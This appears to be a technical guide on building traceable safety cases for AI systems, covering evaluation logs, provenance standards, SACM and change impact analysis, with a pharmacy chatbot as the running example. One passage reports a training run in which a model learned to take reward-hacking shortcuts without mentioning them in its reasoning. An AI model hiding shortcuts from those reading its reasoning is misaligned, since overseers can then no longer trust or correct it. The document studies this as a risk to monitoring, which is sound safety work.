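| System under test | Model with system prompt and stock search; output filter off |
| Model | Requested as `example-4`, which stood for `example-4-20260903`; weights not available |
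| System prompt | `prompt.txt`, SHA-256 `4be1…` |
| Tool | Stock search, commit `91c0…`; every search result is in the transcripts |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 800 tokens; the provider offers no seed |
| Test set | `dose-questions`, commit `e02d…`, SHA-256 `a6f3…`; 500 questions, all in English |
| Filters | Script that removes duplicates, commit `e02d…` |
| Grading rule | Definition of "names a dose", SHA-256 `08bb…` |
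| Harness | Inspect 0.3.285; test code at commit `c37a…`, no uncommitted changes |
| Judge model | `example-judge-2-20260711`, temperature 0, grading prompt SHA-256 `d915…` |
| Human check of the judge | Staff regraded 200 answers and agreed with 197 of the grades |
| Attempts | 4 per question, averaged |
| Result | 2,000 answers planned, 2,000 received, 2,000 graded; 40 named a dose (2.0%) |
| Transcripts | `dose-2026-10-26-a.eval`, SHA-256 `77e4…` |
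| Changes since the run | None |

Two of the lines are easy to leave out, but they affect what the 2% means. The filter was off because this test measures the model alone. If the filter had been on, multiplying the result by the filter's 5% would count its effect twice.

The number of attempts matters because 40 bad answers out of 2,000 could come from 10 questions that fail all four tries or from 40 questions that fail once. If the pharmacy had counted a question as failed after a single bad answer, the failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8% of the 500 questions, depending on how the bad answers were spread. The record needs to include both the number of attempts per question and the rule for combining them.

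### Tools that capture the record

Inspect fills in most of this record automatically. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, each log contains the Git commit of the test code, the software package versions, the model and its settings, and any models used in other roles, such as judge. It also contains the scorers and their arguments, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. For every question, the log can store the input, expected answer, conversation, output and grade. It also counts the answers each scorer graded and left ungraded, which would have exposed the missing grades in *SAGE*. If the service answered with a substitute model during the test, the log lists it.

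Some of the fields need careful reading:

- The entry for the test set has its name, location, size and question IDs, but no fingerprint. Someone can compute one afterwards from the questions and expected answers in the log.
- If the test code had uncommitted changes, the log contains a warning flag but not the changes themselves, so the commit does not identify the code that ran.
- Staff can change some settings while a test is running. The log keeps the original settings and a list of the changes, and a reader who looks only at the original settings will get them wrong.
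- Inspect stores the full request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for errors, unless the user asks for all of them. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that it records the provider's own request numbers in any case, for most large providers.

Each Inspect evaluation has a globally unique ID, which is better for links than the task ID. When someone retries a test that failed halfway, Inspect writes a new log with the same task ID, so a link that contains only the task ID leads to both logs. If staff later correct a grade with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old grade and records who changed it and why. But anyone with access can also rewrite the log file directly, and only a fingerprint stored elsewhere will reveal that change.

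The other tools overlap a good deal, and each of them covers some part of an artifact's history that Inspect does not.

| Tool or standard | What it records | What a safety argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow, an experiment tracker | Parameters, scores, output files and code version of a training or test run | Anything the team's script did not pass to it, often including the judge's prompt and the live settings |
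| DVC (Data Version Control) | Fingerprints of data and model files, and of the inputs and outputs of each processing step | What the labels mean; anything that happens inside a provider's service |
| W3C PROV, a general model of provenance | Things, the activities that used or generated them, and the people or programs responsible | Agreed fields for AI, such as temperature or attempts |
| SPDX 3.0, a bill of materials | Software parts and their fingerprints, plus AI and dataset profiles with training information, limitations, metrics and known bias | The settings, grades and transcripts of individual runs |
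| CycloneDX, a bill of materials | Software parts and their fingerprints, plus a model card with architecture, datasets, performance and intended uses | The same details of individual runs |
| OpenSSF model signing | A signed list of the fingerprints of a model's files | How anyone made or tested the model |
| SLSA build provenance | The fingerprint of a finished file, who built it, with which parameters and from which inputs | How the result behaves |

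A *bill of materials* is a list of everything a product contains. It helps most when, for example, someone finds an error in a dataset and needs to know which systems use it. Since version 1.6, the CycloneDX format has also had fields for claims and the evidence for and against them, mainly so that companies can show that they comply with a standard.

A fingerprint on a web page gives little protection if an attacker can replace both the file and the page. A signature lets anyone check that a particular organisation vouched for the file's exact bytes, though it doesn't show that a model is safe. A *build attestation* is a signed statement about the process that produced those bytes.

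### Models behind an API

All of these methods work only if someone can read the file. The pharmacy reaches its model over the internet through an API, and sees only the text it returns and whatever the provider chooses to report. Wu and colleagues describe model names on such services as claims rather than proof. An honest provider may run the same weights on different software. Others may serve a quantized version without mentioning it, switch between versions from hour to hour, or substitute a cheaper model and report the requested name. In the worst case, the provider recognises test questions and sends only those to the requested model.

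A customer can still test whether the service behaves the same. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, found only one defence that customers can use against a wrong or altered model without the provider's help. They send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the two sets of answers statistically. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected various kinds of alteration with a median power of 77.4%, so it often misses an alteration. The trusted copy requires the original weights, so customers of a closed model can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones.

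The pharmacy could do this by asking the model to name a number from one to ten, ten times on the day of the test and ten times a month later. If it answered "seven" nine times at first and three times later, the difference would be suspicious, since an unchanged model would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. With fifty such prompts, though, one uneven split could easily be chance, so the pharmacy would have to assess all the prompts together. A clear difference is a good reason to repeat the evaluation, but as Wu and colleagues stress, text alone cannot show which part changed or whether the provider meant to change it.

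Stronger checks need the provider's cooperation. One uses a *trusted execution environment*, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines as an isolated part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted and protects its data and code even if the operating system is compromised. The chip can sign a statement about what it has loaded. Schnabl and colleagues use this to bind the fingerprints of a model, a test program and a test set to one result, and later to show a customer that the model answering them is the one that got that result. This is close to an ideal trace link for a safety argument, but in their prototype 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. They expect an overhead of perhaps five times once the protected environment can use graphics processors too. Users must also trust the chip's maker.

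The other check is mathematical. In Song's scheme, the provider publishes one identifier that commits it to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. It then produces a proof for each answer that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. The proof covers only a random sample of the computation, so with the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. The check would still catch a provider who sends the whole question to a cheaper model. Lowering the limit from about half to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Producing one for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters already took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor.

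### Tang's proposal for checkable releases

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, has proposed a way to combine several of these methods. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) notes that "Model 4.5" might be a different model tomorrow than it is today. Outsiders cannot confirm that the system they use is the one the developer tested, or that the published transcripts are complete. Tang thinks proprietary operating systems do better because their components have fingerprints that together form a bill of materials.

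The proposal, from August 2026, has three steps:

1. The developer publishes an identity hash for each deployed snapshot as part of the model's ID.
2. The tests reported in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, run inside a trusted execution environment, which produces a permanent record with complete transcripts, fingerprints of the inputs and a signed attestation.
3. The developer places a copy of the deployed system, identical down to its fingerprint, in escrow. It commits in advance to a condition for revealing it, for example that public models have overtaken it on every risk that people track. Outsiders can then check the hash and the transcripts.

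Until the reveal, Tang suggests, mathematical proofs like Song's could show that the model behind the hash produced particular outputs.

The first step would help the pharmacy immediately, because its staff would know to start a change impact analysis when the hash in the model's ID changed. But it would help only if the provider is honest, since a customer who cannot read the weights cannot compute their hash, and a provider could change the model without changing the ID. Anthropic already promises not to change the model behind an existing ID, and a hash adds little to such a promise until someone can check it. The escrow makes that possible, but perhaps years later, after the pharmacy has moved to another model. Until then, it works mainly as a deterrent. Somebody also has to keep the weights safe and decide when the condition is met, and a developer will have reasons to disagree about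 both.

The hash would also have to cover more than the weights. Tang encountered this when SpaceXAI asked for help releasing the recommendation engine behind X's "For You" feed. Publishing the weights alone would not have identified that system.

Part of the second step already exists. One day before Tang's post, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its models in a secure environment. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

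This secrecy stops a developer from training on the test questions, but it conflicts with Tang's wish for complete transcripts. A developer that cannot read the responses can link its safety argument only to a result and a fingerprint, and must rely on the evaluator to notice grading errors. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, notes that current secure environments are generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and give only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

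### Why an exact replay often fails

Even with a complete record, someone who repeats a test may get different answers. One reason is that computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, for instance when it is serving more customers at once. If two words are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ too. Software that fixes the order can prevent this, and the workshop included a prototype that overcomes such problems, but customers of an API cannot choose how the provider runs its model.

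Random sampling adds further variation unless the provider accepts a seed and discloses how the seed is used. *DiFR* (2025) checks a provider by recomputing its answers, but this also requires the model's weights, so it doesn't work for closed models. Setting the temperature to zero removes the need for a seed, but a dishonest provider could then serve the proper model only for those requests.

An identifier can still refer to one model after customers can no longer run it. For example, Google released `gemini-1.5-pro-001` on 24 May 2024 and retired it exactly a year later.

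For these reasons, the full transcripts are the most important part of the record for the pharmacy to keep. A reviewer can use them to check the 2% figure without calling the model, or to regrade the same 2,000 answers with a better judge or a stricter definition of a dose. A new test of the same system is a separate evaluation run with its own record, and if it gives 3%, the pharmacy should keep both records.

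## Recording link types, conditions and formats

With a complete record of its evaluation run, the pharmacy can link the 2% claim to the run, and the run to everything that went into it. Suppose staff discover that the judge model overlooks doses written out in words, and a colleague rewrites the system prompt. If each link records only that two things are "related", the two cases look alike, because the judge model and the prompt both link to the same log and claim. But the judge model only graded the answers, so a better judge can regrade the stored ones. The new prompt makes the stored answers out of date, so the pharmacy has to put every question to the model again.

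### Five types of link

If each link has a type, staff can see what kind of work a change requires. Five types cover most of what a safety argument for an AI system depends on.

| Type | Example from the pharmacy | What to do if the artifact changes |
|---|---|---|
| A claim *is about* an artifact | The 2% claim is about `example-4-20260903` with one exact system prompt | Look for evidence about the new version, and rewrite or withdraw the claim |
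| Evidence was *produced from* an artifact | The log came from the 500 test questions, the model and the prompt | Run the test again |
| Evidence was *graded by* an artifact | The grades came from the judge model and the definition of "names a dose" | Grade the stored answers again |
| An assumption is *made true by* a configuration | Customers write in English because the website turns away other languages | Check that the new setting still has this effect |
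| A requirement is *met by* an artifact | The output filter, at its current threshold, meets the requirement to block doses | Test the filter against the requirement again |

The language check in the fourth row is new, since no setting previously ensured that the pharmacy's assumption held. An evidence node also needs a plain citation of its log, a link that GSN and CAE already provide.

The "is about" and "produced from" links are easy to confuse because both often lead to the same model. After the provider releases an update, they should lead to different models. The log will always have come from the September model, but the claim is supposed to be about the model that customers use now. Staff should therefore leave the "produced from" link unchanged and check whether the claim still has any evidence. If they point both links at the new model, the record will look up to date but describe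 a test that nobody ran.

A "met by" link joins two artifacts, and a change to either can invalidate the link. For example, if a regulator halves the permitted rate, an unchanged filter may no longer meet the requirement.

### What every link should record

A type is not enough to judge a link a year later. Here is a full record of the link from the pharmacy's assumption to the new language check:

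| Attribute | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| From | Assumption 1, "Customers write in English", SHA-256 of the wording `5d20…` |
| To | `site-settings.yaml`, commit `b7e4…`, entry `accepted_languages` |
| Type | Made true by |
| Valid while | The entry lists only English, and the check runs before the question reaches the model |
| Confirmed | By the website's lead engineer on 28 October 2026, who tried 20 questions in other languages |

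Both ends of a trace link need a fixed identifier. People usually remember to give the artifact one but forget the argument, even though claims get reworded too. If an editor shortens "2% of dose questions in English" to "2% of dose questions", the unchanged log no longer fully supports the claim.

The condition explains why the link holds, so that someone who did not create it can judge whether a change matters. In this case, adding Polish to the list breaks the condition. So does moving the check to after the model's answer, which is easier to miss because the list stays the same. (A condition can also make a link sensitive to only some kinds of change, which is partly a question of granularity.)

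The name and date show who is vouching for the link and which version of the system they were looking at. They matter more when software proposes the links. In Wei and colleagues' method, for example, a language model writes the links between requirements and the parts of a design. A record should then list the program that proposed a link separately from the person who confirmed it, or a reviewer may mistake the program's guess for a person's decision.

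### The argument and its artifacts in SACM

The Object Management Group (OMG), the consortium behind the modelling language UML, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard format for storing safety arguments together with their artifacts. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the version to follow for compliance. A beta of version 2.4 came out in September 2026. *Model based system assurance using the structured assurance case metamodel*, written by people who helped specify SACM, describes the format as richer than earlier ones but says nobody had sufficiently explained how to use it.

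An SACM file keeps the argument and the artifacts in separate packages. The *argument package* contains the claims and an *ArtifactReference* for each artifact that the argument cites, so several claims can cite one log without copying its details. According to OMG, the three main kinds of relationship are *AssertedInference*, which runs from one or more claims to the claim they support; *AssertedEvidence*, which runs from a cited artifact to a claim; and *AssertedContext*, which connects a claim to whatever a reader needs to interpret it. OMG stresses that each relationship is an assertion by the person who drew it. That person can also mark it as a counter-argument or counter-evidence. If the pharmacy repeats its test and gets 3%, it can attach the second log to the 2% claim as counter-evidence.

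The *artifact package* describes the files and the work that produced them. An *Artifact* has a version and a date of creation. OMG also provides a *Resource* for the file's location, *Events* for its history, *Activities* with a start and end time, and *Participants*, which may be people, organisations or tools. A *Property* stores a characteristic such as a test result. An *ArtifactAssetRelationship* can link any two of these. To distinguish a planned test from a finished one, an author can mark an Artifact as abstract, meaning that someone has agreed to produce it but has not done so yet.

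The pharmacy's claim and evaluation run look like this in version 2.3:

| SACM element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | "With the output filter off, the model names a dose in 2% of dose questions in English" |
| ArtifactReference | Represents the log in the argument |
| AssertedEvidence | Runs from that reference to the claim |
| AssertedContext | Runs from references to the model, the system prompt and the definition of "names a dose" to the claim |
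| Artifact | The log `dose-2026-10-26-a.eval`; version `sha256:77e4…`; date 26 October 2026 |
| Resource | The path to the log file |
| Property | 40 of 2,000 answers named a dose |
| Activity | The evaluation run, from 09:14 to 10:02 UTC |
| Participant | Inspect 0.3.285, the program that ran the test |
| Five more Artifacts | Model, system prompt, test set, judge model and definition, each with its version or fingerprint |
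| ArtifactAssetRelationship "output of" | From the log to the Activity |
| ArtifactAssetRelationship "produced from" | From the log to the model, the system prompt and the test set |
| ArtifactAssetRelationship "graded by" | From the log to the judge model and the definition |

SACM 2.3 has no "is about" relationship, so the example uses AssertedContext. This gives the model and the definition the same relation to the claim, although the model is the claim's subject and the definition only explains a phrase in it. OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4* lists a fix that lets a claim name its subject directly. It also lists a general dependency relation, which would suit the link from an assumption to a setting.

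A file can follow the SACM standard and still make a poor set of trace links. An Artifact's version is optional, so a valid file may cite only "the model". The type of an ArtifactAssetRelationship is recorded only as free text in its name or description. If one engineer writes "graded by" and another writes "scored with", a search for either phrase misses the links labeled with the other. The pharmacy therefore needs its own fixed list of types. It also has to decide where to record who confirmed each link and when, and SACM's general-purpose name-value pairs are a reasonable place.

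Version 2.3 also restricts links less than its designers wanted. The issue list for OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* includes a complaint that it "allowed anything to be connected to anything" and a separate request for precise rules on what each relationship may join. With such rules, software could reject some mistakes before a person has to find them, for example a link that names a claim as the judge of a log.

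### Links that a tool can follow

A reference such as "see the October test report" is enough for a person willing to search. Wei and colleagues call a link *executable* when it carries enough information for a tool to find and load both ends by itself, even if the two ends are in different formats. They contrast this with "soft links", which lead to a whole file or diagram that someone must then search for the affected part.

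To follow the link between the 2% claim and its log, a tool has to open the argument and find the claim, then fetch the log and compare its fingerprint with the recorded one. It also needs the file's format, which here is an Inspect log, and the score's position in the log. It can then divide 40 by 2,000 and compare the result with the number in the claim. The format that Wei and colleagues use stores a version and a location for each end of a link. A link needs both, because the tool uses the location to find the log and the fingerprint to check whether somebody has replaced it.

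SACM 2.3 provides no way to refer to part of an external document. The draft of 2.4 adds one, along with a field for the document's address. The field can hold several addresses in order of preference, as long as they all lead to the same document, so a link can still work if one server is lost.

Recording this information doesn't require special software. Wei and colleagues cite a figure that 61% of companies manage their requirements solely in word processors and spreadsheets. A spreadsheet can hold executable links, one per row, if it has columns for the two locations, the two fingerprints and the file formats. A short script can then follow the links. Tools that automatically re-evaluate an argument need executable links.

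An executable link can still be wrong. If someone links the claim to the previous week's run, the tool will load the wrong log without reporting an error. Tools also can't load a model that stays on the provider's servers.

### Evidence that supports a claim only together

A spreadsheet with one link per row does not show when a claim depends on several links together. The pharmacy's top claim needs both test results and a third claim, that the filter works as well on this model's doses as it did in its own test. The spreadsheet lists these as three rows, each marked "supports". If the third claim is false, the other two rows still make the top claim look well supported, although the multiplication behind it is no longer valid.

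Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, examines this problem for AI agents that change existing software. Such an agent inherits test results, type checks and proofs from earlier work, and Goswami asks for the cheapest selection of them that still establishes every property the change must preserve. The answer depends on an *inference graph*, which contains rules of the form

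$$a \land b \Rightarrow c$$

meaning that *a* and *b* together establish *c*. A property may have several rules, in which case any one of them is enough.

The test for a selection of evidence *S* has two steps. First, list every property that some item in *S* establishes directly. Then look for a rule whose conditions are all on the list, add its conclusion, and repeat until nothing new appears. The finished list is the *closure* of *S*, written $Cn_G(S)$ for a graph *G*. If *R* is the set of required properties, the evidence is sufficient exactly when

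$$R \subseteq Cn_G(S)$$

In the pharmacy's case, the rule adds the top claim to the list only when all three of its conditions are on the list. The tests of the model and the filter put two of them on the list, so the rule does not apply until there is evidence for the third.

One of Goswami's examples closely resembles the pharmacy's filter. IronBlocks is a program, built by coding agents, that must never carry out an invalid action. Showing that it is safe requires evidence both that it recognises invalid actions and that this verdict decides whether an action goes ahead. Goswami compares the full graph with a baseline that splits each joint rule into separate links, so that "*a* and *b* together support *c*" becomes "*a* supports *c*" and "*b* supports *c*". For IronBlocks, the baseline accepted either piece of evidence alone, while the closure test rejected each piece on its own.

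Goswami then generated 249 artificial graphs in eight families and ran 267 evaluations on them. The baseline reported nonexistent support in all 135 evaluations from the four families with joint premises, and in none of the 132 from the other four. The overall error rate of about half therefore depends on how many graphs of each family Goswami generated, and does not estimate how often real teams make this error. Goswami also acknowledges that the baseline fails by design, since it discards information that the test needs. The study is more useful for showing how bad the error can get. In 30 of the 135 cases, the baseline reported support for the required properties even though all the evidence in the graph together was not enough to establish them.

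The pharmacy can easily fix this in a spreadsheet by adding a column for a group number and agreeing that rows with the same number count only together. Rows with different numbers are then alternatives. These are also worth recording, because if two independent tests each suffice for a claim, losing one should not raise an alarm about the claim.

In SACM 2.3, a single AssertedInference can have several claims as its source. Anyone moving to version 2.4 should check whether this is still allowed, because one of OMG's notes on the draft limits an inference to a single premise while another allows several. If the single-premise rule is adopted, the pharmacy could group its three claims, since the draft allows a group to act as one assertion.

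Goswami's graphs have two limits that matter for safety arguments. First, new evidence can add conclusions but never remove them, so a second test with a result of 3% could not count against the 2% claim. A failed check stays in the record but establishes nothing. Second, Goswami assumes that each piece of evidence still applies to the system. If a changed setting makes an assumption false, the closure test detects this only if the rule includes that assumption as a condition.

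### Assumptions and the settings behind them

Links from assumptions are the easiest to leave out because making an assumption, unlike running an evaluation, leaves no log. The setting relevant to an assumption is also often in a part of the system that the tests did not cover.

The pharmacy's multiplication, for example, assumes that the customer sees only what the filter has passed, as in IronBlocks. Nobody has recorded this assumption, because it seemed obvious. Then a web developer turns on streaming, which displays each word as soon as the model produces it. The filter still catches 95% of the doses, but only after the customer has read them. Both test logs are still correct, and every link in the record is intact. A "made true by" link from the assumption to the streaming setting would have led the developer to the argument.

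A team can find such assumptions by asking, for each inference step, what setting could make it fail without changing any log. For the multiplication, the answers include the streaming setting, the switch that turns the filter on, and any route to the model that bypasses the website. SACM helps a little with tracking assumptions, because an author can declare a claim to be assumed and a script can then list all assumptions that have no link to a configuration. The draft of SACM 2.4 also separates this declaration from the mark for a defeated claim, so a team can record both that a claim was an assumption and that it turned out to be false.

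Some assumptions depend on how a developer trained the model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, usually with the help of another model, to catch misbehaviour such as shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The model learned to mention shortcuts less, though it did not necessarily take fewer.

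*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run in which a penalty had access to the model's reasoning. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often, but the exact figures may not carry over to other models, because the runs were small and Google did not use the penalised one for any product.

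A safety argument might claim that reading the model's reasoning catches most shortcuts. Even a reader who notices every shortcut the model mentions would miss about one in nine at the start of such a run and more than one in three at the end. The claim assumes that training did not teach the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, so it needs a "made true by" link to the training configuration, specifically the part that determines which text the penalties apply to. Without that link, an engineer who changes the penalty has no reason to open the safety argument. The condition on the link should cover every stage of training, because later stages start from the weights that earlier ones produced.

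The link should also lead to the training configuration that actually ran, ideally together with a sample of the text that the penalty was computed on. Google applied its penalty to the reasoning by accident, so a training plan written beforehand would presumably have listed the reasoning as exempt.

The pharmacy cannot see its provider's training configuration. If its argument relied on the model's written reasoning, the link could lead only to a dated statement from the provider, and the pharmacy should record that it has not been able to check that statement.

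## How fine the links should be

Staff use a link's type and condition to decide what to do when they reach it. How many links they reach after a change depends on how fine the links are. A team can make either end of a link finer. It can link a phrase instead of a whole claim, or a single training sample instead of a whole release, and each choice saves a different kind of work.

### How a change spreads through an argument

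*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact procedure for change impact analysis on a GSN argument. The procedure marks every node *revise*, *recheck* or *reuse*. *Revise* means the wording may need rewriting because it refers to something that changed, *recheck* means the node may no longer be true or valid, and *reuse* means the node can be kept as it is. If a programmer only renames the function that opens a car door, a claim that mentions the old name needs revising. If the programmer changes how the door opens, a claim about the door may need rechecking even though its wording is still fine.

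The procedure starts from the old system, the new system, the argument and the trace links between them:

1. List everything that the change added, deleted or modified.
2. In both versions of the system, add whatever depends on those elements.
3. Cross the trace links into the argument. Mark a node *revise* if it links directly to a deleted or modified element, and *recheck* if it links only to the other elements on the list.
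4. Spread through the argument. From each *revise* node, go one step to its direct neighbours, both above and below, and mark them *recheck*. From each *recheck* node, go up to the claims that rest on it, and keep going until no new node appears.
5. Mark everything else *reuse*.

Step 4 goes both up and down from a *revise* node because evidence that supported the old wording of a claim may not support the new one. The effects of revising a context node spread further, to every node that inherits the context.

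The example in the paper is a car's electric sliding door, which may only move when the car is travelling at 15 km/h or less. A control unit reads the driver's switch, gets the car's speed from another unit and powers the door's motor. A redundant switch on the power line cuts the power above 15 km/h, whatever the control unit does. In the example, the engineers then remove this second switch.

Four claims, B3 to B6, and the evidence for each mention that switch, so eight nodes need revision. Claim B2 is about the control unit, which the system's diagram connects to the switch, so B2 needs a recheck. Spreading the rechecks through the argument brings their total to four. Claim B1 gets *reuse* because it has no link to any part of the system.

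Kokaly and colleagues describe the procedure as sound, meaning that it never overlooks an affected node, though it does raise false alarms. But B1 shows that this depends on the links having been recorded. The procedure marks every node without links as *reuse*, whether the node depends on nothing or somebody forgot to record its dependencies.

### Linking phrases instead of whole claims

Kokaly and colleagues propose six refinements to reduce unnecessary work. The only one whose effort they estimate is linking the individual phrases in a claim. Claim B3, for example, is that the second unit sends accurate vehicle speed to the redundant switch. It contains three phrases that refer to the system: the unit, the vehicle speed and the switch. If the switch is removed, an engineer has to check all three phrases when one link joins the whole claim to the system, but only the phrase about the switch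 when each phrase has its own link.

They assume a revision counts as 2 units and a recheck as 1. A claim that needs revision counts as 2 × (1 + the number of phrases to revise), and an evidence node that needs revision counts as 2.

| Nodes | Phrases | Cost with whole-claim links | Cost with phrase links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim B3 | 3 | 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
| Claim B4 | 3 | 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
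| Claim B5 | 6 | 2 × (1 + 6) = 14 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
| Claim B6 | 2 | 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
| Four evidence nodes to revise | – | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Four nodes to recheck | – | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Total | | **48** | **28** |

The drop from 48 to 28 comes from one small example with assumed costs. Even there it is doubtful, because once the redundant switch is gone, people will delete a claim about what that switch receives rather than correct one phrase in it.

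Phrase links also leave the number of marked nodes unchanged, at twelve. All of the savings come from less rewriting, which Kokaly and colleagues expect to take more effort than rechecking. For an AI system, rechecking often takes more effort. The pharmacy can reword its 2% claim in a minute, but rechecking it may mean putting 500 questions to the model again. If a revision took 1 unit of effort and a recheck took 10, phrase links would reduce the total from 62 to 52, a saving of 16% instead of 42%.

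### Links that ignore some changes

Another refinement does reduce the number of marked nodes, by giving each link a list of the kinds of change it is sensitive to and ignoring all others. Suppose a car door's state can be "open" or "closed", and a claim says that the car warns the driver if the door is open above 15 km/h. If an engineer adds a third state, "stuck", the claim still holds, so a link that ignores added states avoids a false alarm. But if the claim says that the car warns the driver whenever the door is *not closed*, it also covers a stuck door, and the same setting would hide a real problem. An expert has to fill in these lists, and any mistake can make the procedure miss a node.

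The risk is greater with a language model. The pharmacy might decide that its 2% claim depends only on the part of the system prompt about medicines. Then a colleague adds "Always answer the customer's question in full" to the part about tone. The model processes both parts together and may start naming doses, but the link does not flag the change.

The remaining refinements carry similar traps:

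- If either of two claims is enough to support a third, a doubt about one of them need not trigger a recheck of the third. Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the loss of confidence.
- If new evidence is stronger than the old, the claim it supports can stand. This is safe only if the new test measured the same thing.
- If someone merely renames a part, the claims that mention it need new wording but no recheck. That works for a door switch. A language model, however, reads the names of its tools, so a new name may change when it uses them.
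- If a change affects only the integrity level that the car standard ISO 26262 assigns to a claim, an engineer can revise the level and leave the claim alone.

None of these helps with additions such as the leaflet tool. Step 2 also examines the new system, so the procedure can find existing nodes that an added part affects, but it will not produce a new claim, such as "the assistant never reads out a dose from a leaflet".

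Very fine links make additions easier to overlook, since a new part has no links yet. One coarse link, from the top claim to the release manifest, is therefore worth keeping. When the manifest gains a line, someone should check whether the argument needs a new claim, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require repeating any tests.

### What finer links cost in software projects

Most of the measurements come from links between requirements and code, where a link can end at a package, a class within it, or a single method within the class. In *Determining the cost-quality trade-off for automated software traceability*, Egyed, Biffl and colleagues (2005) compared levels of detail in a modelling tool, an industrial route planner and a movie player, and found that the level greatly affects both the effort the links take and their quality.

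It is less clear how much effort finer links add. Ingram and Riddle's *Cost-Benefits of Traceability* (2012) reviews this work and first reports that each finer level raised the effort by an order of magnitude, then, five pages later, by 10%. Another study in the review, by Matthias Heindl and Stefan Biffl, supports a large increase. It measured about 10 minutes per requirement for links to classes and 45 minutes for links to methods. The benefit grew more slowly than the effort because many classes contained only a few methods, so a link to the class was already nearly as precise. Linking only the most important requirements to methods and the others to classes or packages saved 30–70% of the effort of linking everything in detail.

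In *Effort and Quality of Recovering Requirements-to-Code Traces* (Grünbacher, Graf and Egyed, 2010), 100 people linked requirements to code in two open-source programs, first to classes and then to methods. The programs' main developers supplied the correct answers. The links were good, but people who spent more effort did not produce better ones.

False alarms can sometimes be reduced with little effort after the links exist. Egyed's group used a program to propose links and score their strength. According to Ingram and Riddle, the weakest 10% of the links contained only 1% of the true ones, so deleting them removed mostly errors. That 1% still matters for a safety argument, because deleting a true link could cause a node to be missed. Ingram and Riddle expect engineers on safety-critical projects to accept extra false alarms rather than risk missing a link.

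Heindl and Biffl, in *An Initial Tracing Activity Model to Balance Tracing Agility and Formalism*, compared whole tracing strategies at an Austrian bank. They estimated the work of updating the tests for a web application with 124 requirements and 700 test cases after 20 changes, each affecting six test cases.

| Strategy | Linking in advance | Work after the 20 changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
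| No links, new test cases for every change | 0 hours | 680 hours | 680 hours |
| Links to every test case | 350 hours | 172.8 hours | 522.8 hours |
| Links to groups of test cases, refined when a change arrives | 70 hours | 325 hours | 395 hours |

The 172.8 hours are too high because the study multiplies by the six test cases twice. Multiplying once gives 28.8 hours, for a total of 378.8. Detailed links would then take the least time, as the study's text concludes, although its printed totals are lowest for coarse links. The 325 hours may contain the same mistake, but the study gives no breakdown of them. The 680 hours are also unreliable, because they include comparing only six new test cases with the old ones, when 20 changes would produce 120.

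The estimates of 350 and 70 hours of up-front work are simpler, and their ratio of five to one is close to that of the 45 and 10 minutes per requirement. Detailed links therefore take 280 more hours to set up, which must be recovered through the time they save on each change. That takes about 37 changes using the printed figures, or about 19 with the correction. An application that changes 20 times in its life might never recover the hours, but a system prompt that someone edits every week would do so within a year. The study assumed that all links stay correct, so neither figure includes upkeep.

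Egyed, Grünbacher and colleagues (2007), in *Value-Based Requirements Traceability*, conclude from three case studies that the first set of links should cover the system broadly but can be imprecise, and that teams can refine the valuable links later. This order also suits safety arguments, because a missing link can leave a false claim uncorrected, while an imprecise one causes extra work.

### A formula for the trade-off

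The costs can be put into one formula. It is an illustration and does not come from any of these studies:

$$C = uL + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i\,r + m_i\,h\right)$$

*L* is the number of links and *u* is the upkeep per link. For change $i$ of $n$, $f_i$ is the number of false alarms and $m_i$ is the number of missed nodes. The loss from each needless recheck is *r*, and the loss from each miss is *h*.

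Suppose the pharmacy makes 40 changes a year. Upkeep takes half an hour per link, a recheck takes three hours, and a miss counts as 200 hours. All the figures in this table are invented too.

| Links end at | Links | Upkeep | False alarms per change | Missed nodes per change | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
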